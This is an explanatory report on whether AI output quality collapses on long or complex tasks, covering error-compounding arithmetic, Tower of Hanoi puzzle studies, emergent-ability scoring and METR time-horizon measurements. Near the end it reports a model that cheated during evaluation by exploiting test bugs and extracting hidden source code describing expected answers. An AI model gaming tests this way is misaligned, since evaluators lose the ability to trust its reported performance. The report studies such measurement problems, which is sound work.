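# Does the quality of generative AI output collapse on complex tasks, and would fixing that take a new technology?

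## What the claim says and what a cliff would look like

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other material on request. Most of the systems that write text are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. People use them for work ranging from emails to legal drafts. A common complaint is that the output is good on short, simple tasks but that its quality collapses on long, nuanced or specialist ones, especially in writing. People who make this complaint often add that more computing power and better tools will not close the gap, and that only a new technology will.

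Either half of the claim can be true without the other. Quality might drop sharply at some level of difficulty today, yet next year's model, built the same way, might handle that level easily. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) take roughly this view in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*. They describe a threshold beyond which AI no longer makes up for a worker's missing expertise, but say the wall "is not fixed" and will shift as the technology improves. Alternatively, quality might decline only gradually as tasks get harder, but improvement might still level off well below a good professional's standard, however much developers spend. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues for something close to the second half of the claim without needing the first. Newport thinks the extra training that developers now give their models yields better products but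 no more great leaps.

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suggests that smaller models with good software around them may already be good enough for some tasks. If so, fixing a failure on those tasks would take neither a bigger model nor a new technology.

### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop never changes a token it has already produced, so a model can only correct a mistake later in the text. A reasoning model uses the same loop to write out intermediate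 working before it answers, which gives it a chance to catch errors before the user sees them.

The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the request, any documents and its own output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. The window is a hard limit, but performance usually weakens well before the text reaches it. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design that relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the result in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff".

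For longer work, developers run the model as an agent, meaning an LLM that acts in a loop and uses tools such as search, files or code. The harness is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and keeps the notes. It can work around a short context window by summarising earlier work and restarting from the summary, at the risk of dropping a detail that matters later. It can also split the work between agents. Anthropic built a harness for long programming jobs in which one agent plans, one writes the code and one evaluates it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. So when an agent fails three hours into a task, the fault may lie with the model or the harness, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

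### Three ways for a task to be complex

"Complex" covers at least three different things. The most familiar is length, which is hard to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed only two things in the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. That task is long if we count actions but very short if we count outside changes. Repeated failures can also inflate the count, turning a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Researchers therefore often measure length by how long a skilled person would need. A long task also doesn't have to involve a long text. Chen and colleagues point out that a job of many steps can fit in a small context window if the harness condenses the record as it goes.

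A task can also be complex because its quality is hard to score. Programs and formal proofs are checkable, because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Essays can't be checked this way, so testers have to ask human readers or use an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output), and the result then depends partly on who or what does the judging. Much of the best evidence on long tasks comes from checkable work, so applying it to prose takes some guesswork.

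The last kind is specialist knowledge. An expert could mark a two-paragraph answer on a point of tax law in a minute, but a model that lacks the relevant rule will get it wrong every time.

These difficulties may not all cause the same pattern of failure. Length gives errors more chances to occur, but missing knowledge and flat prose may be as bad at the start of a text as at the end.

### Cliff, slope and moving cliff

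In this report, a cliff is a sharp fall in quality when a task gets slightly harder or longer, and a slope is a gradual fall. On a slope, users get some warning and can shorten the task a little to get slightly better output, but near a cliff, slightly extending a task that went well can ruin the output.

A third possibility is a cliff that moves outward with each generation of models. A fixed cliff and a moving one look the same in a test of a single model, so telling them apart requires repeating the test on later models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers added resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets served no purpose. A user who had generalised from Sonnet 4.5 to all LLMs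 would have been wrong about Opus 4.5.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error makes the whole task fail. If errors are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length: success falls to a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Success falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% reliability and after 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

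| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

As one model attempts longer tasks, its success rate declines gradually. At 99% reliability per step, it falls from 90% at ten steps to 61% at fifty, 37% at a hundred and 13% at two hundred, with each added step removing 1% of what is left. (Researchers often plot this curve with a logarithmic length axis, which makes it look flat at first and then steep.) Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares the decline to radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing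 one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A cliff would have to be steeper than this, with steps becoming less reliable as the task went on.

If a task stays fixed at 300 steps while the model improves, the success rate rises from 0.2% at 98% reliability per step to 5% at 99% and 74% at 99.9%. Someone who tried the task on each new release would see two models nearly always fail and the third mostly succeed, although per-step reliability had risen by less than two percentage points. This is why Sinha and colleagues warn that tests on short tasks can give an illusion of slowing progress.

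How much failure the user can tolerate matters as much as the model. Ord estimates that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success it is about a seventieth, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides it by ten again. So a model that completes 693-step tasks half the time can complete only about ten steps with 99% success. To someone whose work allows no errors, a gradual decline will feel like a sudden collapse on very short tasks.

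These calculations rest on assumptions that real models don't meet. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which improves their results on long tasks, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step tends to fall as a task goes on. In one set of mostly software tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% length at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length, somewhat below the third that the formula predicts. Ord sensibly treats the formula as a baseline for measuring such departures.

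### How the scoring rule can make a cliff

The same arithmetic applies within a single answer when the marking is all-or-nothing. On a sum with a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time will average 2.5 correct digits and get the whole sum right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it will average 4.5 correct digits and get the whole sum right 59% of the time. The partial-credit score less than doubles, while the all-or-nothing score rises almost twentyfold.

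Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, applied this to how models improve with size. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and that seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic questions in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as models grew. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the same answers improved steadily. Adding more test questions also showed that the small models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

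Later work has weakened the argument but not refuted it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can make a model look better than it is. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Other researchers found jumps even with measures that have no threshold. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), replaced right-or-wrong marks on two multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the tipping point remained. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked small models during training and found that the probability of the right token jumped within a short interval.

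Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an attractive way to reconcile these results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the size at which a skill appeared, the runs split into those that had learned it and those that had not, with few in between. The jump was real for any single run, but the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

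Those studies compare models of different sizes, or one model at different points in its training. The complaint about generative AI is about a finished model given harder and harder tasks, so the lessons that carry over are mainly the arithmetic and the need to check how the tests were scored. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes right, because one false step invalidates a proof. But a report with one weak paragraph is still mostly good, and marking reports pass or fail would make a gradual decline in quality look like a cliff.

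Other test rules can do the same. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web-browsing tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly when limited to 100 steps and 76.5% when limited to 200, with steady gains in between. The 100-step limit therefore caused a good part of the apparent failure at that length.

### What would count as a new technology

The second half of the claim depends on what "new technology" means, and people use the term in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, it means scaling the existing approach with larger networks, more data, and more computing power for training or for working through each answer. People who say a new technology is necessary mean that scaling will not be enough. Supporters of scaling disagree. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2022, "It’s all about scale now!" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The usual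 objection to scaling is its cost, and Raffel cites an estimate that the price of training a leading model grows about fivefold each year.

A new training method changes how the same kind of network learns. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are the main example. Developers kept the transformer and rewarded it for reaching correct answers through written-out working. A new architecture, which is a new technology in the strongest sense, would replace the transformer with a different kind of system. There are hints that this could help. Baherwani and colleagues found that an alternative design called MLP-Mixer beat a transformer by an order of magnitude at learning the pattern behind an artificial task. They note that they saw this on only one such task, which is very different from writing a good report.

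Much of the disagreement is about whether reasoning models count as a new technology. If a new training method is enough to qualify, one arrived in 2024, and any improvement it brought on long tasks supports the people who said that scaling alone would not be enough. If only a new architecture qualifies, the same improvement is evidence against them, because reasoning models still use the transformer.

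## Tower of Hanoi: the puzzle test in which accuracy collapsed

The most widely discussed evidence that accuracy collapses suddenly as tasks get more complex comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles of steadily increasing size and found that accuracy dropped to almost nothing beyond a certain size.

The researchers chose puzzles because a model's training data may include the questions from published mathematics tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. The researchers could also increase a puzzle's difficulty gradually and check every move with a simulator.

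### The four puzzles and the point of collapse

Tower of Hanoi starts with n disks stacked on the first of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other across one empty space and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top ones. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, actor-agent pairs or blocks.

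Most comparisons used matched pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary LLM with the same underlying network. OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model related to R1 were also tested for accuracy. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A single illegal move made an attempt fail, but solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

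On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. At medium difficulty the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts (about four successes, given the sample size) and collapsed at nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reported a similar collapse for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, at roughly seven to eight disks. In the other puzzles, the models failed on problems that take far fewer moves. They failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves, and at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In River Crossing, Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

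Two further findings drew most of the attention. The reasoning models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The models also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the researchers put a solution method in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because devising a method should take more work than following one. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

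The result with the supplied method is more reliable for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Hanoi pseudocode is a complete recipe. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. Checker Jumping does have a direct strategy, which *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, includes in the prompt.

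### Why one more disk is a large step

To move a stack of n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

If the chance of getting each move right stays fixed, adding one disk roughly squares the chance of solving the whole puzzle. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of solving it falls from 77% with eight disks to 36% with ten.

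| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Plotted against the number of disks, each of these columns drops sharply, even though the model's reliability per move stays the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) object in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the Apple paper doesn't compare its results with a constant-reliability baseline. For R1, a constant reliability of 99.3% per move would give its 18.2% success rate at eight disks and about 3% at nine, which is less than one success in 25 attempts. So R1's collapse at nine disks is about what we should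 expect even if its moves were just as reliable as at eight.

Apple's researchers argue against this reading in their revised paper, noting that with ten disks the first error typically comes around move 100 of 1,023. That is good evidence that the models weren't running out of room for their output, but it also fits an accumulation of errors, because a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is. The researchers also ran R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This doesn't rule out accumulation either, since the most probable token can be wrong. Their finding that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten is harder to explain by accumulation, because at constant reliability the first error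 should come at about the same point in both. Perhaps larger puzzles make each move a little harder, though 25 attempts per size is a small sample.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle the same size. The models it tested had to write only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors add up.

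A model may make an error and continue as if the answer were still correct. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces a seven-disk answer from Qwen3-4B, a small model run with reasoning switched off. The first 22 moves are correct, but the 23rd is illegal because it puts disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The answer continues for another 40 moves and ends at move 63 of the necessary 127, with the statement that all the disks have reached the target peg.

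Accumulated errors can't explain the failures in River Crossing. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would solve an 11-move puzzle 93% of the time. River Crossing is difficult because each move is hard to work out, even when the puzzle needs few of them. In Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines each move, whereas in River Crossing the player has to search for a safe group to send and check both banks after every trip. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web also contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles for a model to learn from.

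### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

The reply that most people saw was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). It originally listed "C. Opus", meaning Claude Opus, as first author, and Claude wrote most of it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen had meant the paper, including its errors, as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen later admitting that people had taken what was supposed to be "obvious satire" for a real paper. Its objections may still be good, and other critics raised some of them seriously.

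Lawsen argues that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. In an earlier version, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, wrongly assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen argues there instead that models cut long answers short even when they have room left, and cites an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This surely happens sometimes, but stopping early doesn't produce illegal moves, and with eight disks Apple's simulator typically found one around the 40th or 50th move of 255. The objection about the output limit does hold for the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above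 twelve disks.

The fall in reasoning effort is harder to interpret, because token counts alone can't show whether a model gave up sensibly or just failed to try. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses the Apple paper in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, he calls the fall "evidence of good judgment", because writing out thousands of error-prone moves is a poor way to solve the problem. That is plausible for fifteen disks, which a short program could solve, but less so for an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

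Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles. Apple originally tested the models on River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution, and marked them down for not solving it. The revised paper drops those sizes, explaining that they need a boat for four. This changes the result only slightly, because the models were already failing at three pairs. Lawsen also complains that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution. The prompt in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

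The ban on tools matters more. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials to give a reliable figure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. That defence is fair if the aim is to study the network alone. But people who want a job done have no reason to remove the tools, and Chan points out that ordinary chatbots already include a code interpreter.

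Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer tested models on River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes labeled solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved that puzzle and then one with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved the five-pair puzzle with Python, but with 20 pairs it carried out a flawed plan and didn't catch the mistake. The first plan from o4-mini was also flawed, but it simulated the plan, found the fault and switched to a method that worked.

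The 20-pair success is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two actor–agent pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Partners always stay together, so there is no risk of breaking the safety rule. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence, because the same model failed it without tools and solved it with them. That solution takes the model past the size at which Apple's models collapsed, but the evidence is a handful of ChatGPT conversations, with no success rate over repeated trials.

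### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, without letting the model run any code. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no reasoning before it answers, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their harness calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software passes both to the next call and leaves out the earlier history. Tower of Hanoi suits this approach because a player can solve it while remembering only the last move. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

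Splitting the task up is not enough by itself. Even at 99.9% per move, a run of a million moves would almost certainly fail. So the harness asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of every other answer. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

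1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

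Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. The harness therefore discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the team had found that such answers often came from muddled reasoning. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never got the same step wrong. In the full run, one step still took 18 rounds to settle.

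Before the full run, the team also measured how often various models got a single isolated move wrong, and found that the rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This is strong evidence that accuracy on individual moves does not collapse in larger puzzles. A move in a 20-disk puzzle is about as easy as one in a small puzzle, provided the model handles it in isolation. The team fixed the collapse with a better harness around a small model, without a new architecture or extra training.

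This fix suits a particular kind of task, though. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step. Supplying the strategy helped less than it might seem, because it is the one LLMs suggest most often when asked. But someone still had to recognise that the task could be divided into a million small steps, and that a short list of disk positions would provide enough information for each call. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and mostly tested execution. They report promising early results from a version in which models split up large multiplication problems themselves, but leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can find a workable way to divide.

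Voting also depends on counting identical answers. That works for Hanoi, where correct moves match exactly, but two good paragraphs are almost never identical, and whether a paragraph is good may depend on something forty pages earlier. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. That might work for a fact or a figure, but I'd be surprised if it helped much with an argument.

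### Models of 2026, and which conclusions survive

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a similar test on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. It tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell quickly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that varied from puzzle to puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. So the pattern persisted in these newer models, although models released since may fail at different sizes.

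Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the fall was sudden. They also expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. Yet their own formula for Tower of Hanoi produces an abrupt fall even when every move is equally reliable, as long as that reliability is below 100%. A stricter test is to measure how far accuracy drops with each added disk. If the reliability of each move stays constant, one more disk squares the success rate, which lowers it by at most about 25 percentage points, as when 50% becomes 25%. A clearly larger drop would mean that the moves themselves had become less reliable.

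Apple's central observation still holds. Reasoning models of early 2025, working in text alone, could not write out long solutions reliably, even when given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. Apple's claim of a fundamental barrier to reasoning is much weaker. Most of the collapse on Tower of Hanoi came from small errors adding up, and a weaker model solved the puzzle with 20 disks once software tracked the position and checked each move by vote. River Crossing is better evidence for Apple's view, because the models failed within a few moves, but o4-mini solved a larger version once it could run code.

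## How success falls as a task gets longer

On Tower of Hanoi, small errors added up until the whole answer failed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed more broadly that the same must happen to any long text an LLM writes.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If the text can never get back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is the pⁿ formula with tokens as the steps. At one bad token in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same verdict from a talk in September 2025. ("Auto-regressive" is the technical term for token-by-token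 generation.)

The algebra is undisputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman asked whether training might bring a text back to the truth. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant adds that a text can differ from everything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

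A model is much more likely to stay on track through a long task if it can repair its mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps but has a 20% chance of repairing the mistake at each later step. Without repairs, it would have a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps. With them, the chance levels off at about 95%, however long the task gets. This only helps with mistakes that can be undone, unlike sending an email to the wrong person.

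Real models do repair some mistakes, as o4-mini did when it simulated its River Crossing plan and found the fault. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that prompting a model to reconsider can also change right answers to wrong ones, and recommends that testers count these changes as well as the repairs. So LeCun's argument shows what would happen to a model that never recovered from a mistake, and we can find out how close real models come to that only by experiment.

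### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests little besides a model's ability to carry out many steps in a row. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. On each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model only has to execute, because the user's words provide the plan and the knowledge it needs is in the dictionary.

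The team first tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without any intermediate working. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. The models did worse than the simple formula would suggest from their first turn because their accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

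Accuracy might have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of false totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. An LLM learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

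Larger models handled longer tasks better, but size didn't help with self-conditioning. Models of over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, however, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because these models learn from rewards for getting the answer right, and because they work out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers. For models that don't reason, telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing old turns from the history reduced it. That result further supports the design of the harness that solved the million-move puzzle, which kept the earlier history out of every call.

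The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If every step were equally reliable, Gemini would be about 99.8% accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%. That difference would barely show on a test of short questions, but it would be enough for GPT-5 to go eighteen times as far as Gemini.

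The GPT-5 result also counts against LeCun's view, because training has greatly reduced e without the major redesign that he thought necessary. Even if GPT-5 wrote only one token for each addition, it can't have made uncorrected errors in more than about one token in 10,000. This doesn't refute the formula, because a small enough e is compatible with a correct answer of any finite length.

Adding numbers is not much like writing a report. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which has many possible actions and often several good plans. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop, where the agent shops online.

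### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how models perform on longer and more varied work. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

METR uses tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

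METR next fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes this curve as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The value of h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%. For GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's evaluation, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

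The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's human testers come to each task without background, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the project. METR aims to measure work in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a system where every fix reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

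### The newest horizons, and how far to trust them

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR later estimated a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve.

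*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

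The direction is much more certain than the individual figures. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model succeeded on most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. In May, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours measured with those tasks was unreliable.

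Cheating makes success on long tasks even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model that METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

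The human timings are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis without treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely increases between two and thirty minutes of human time, but increases steadily above that. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

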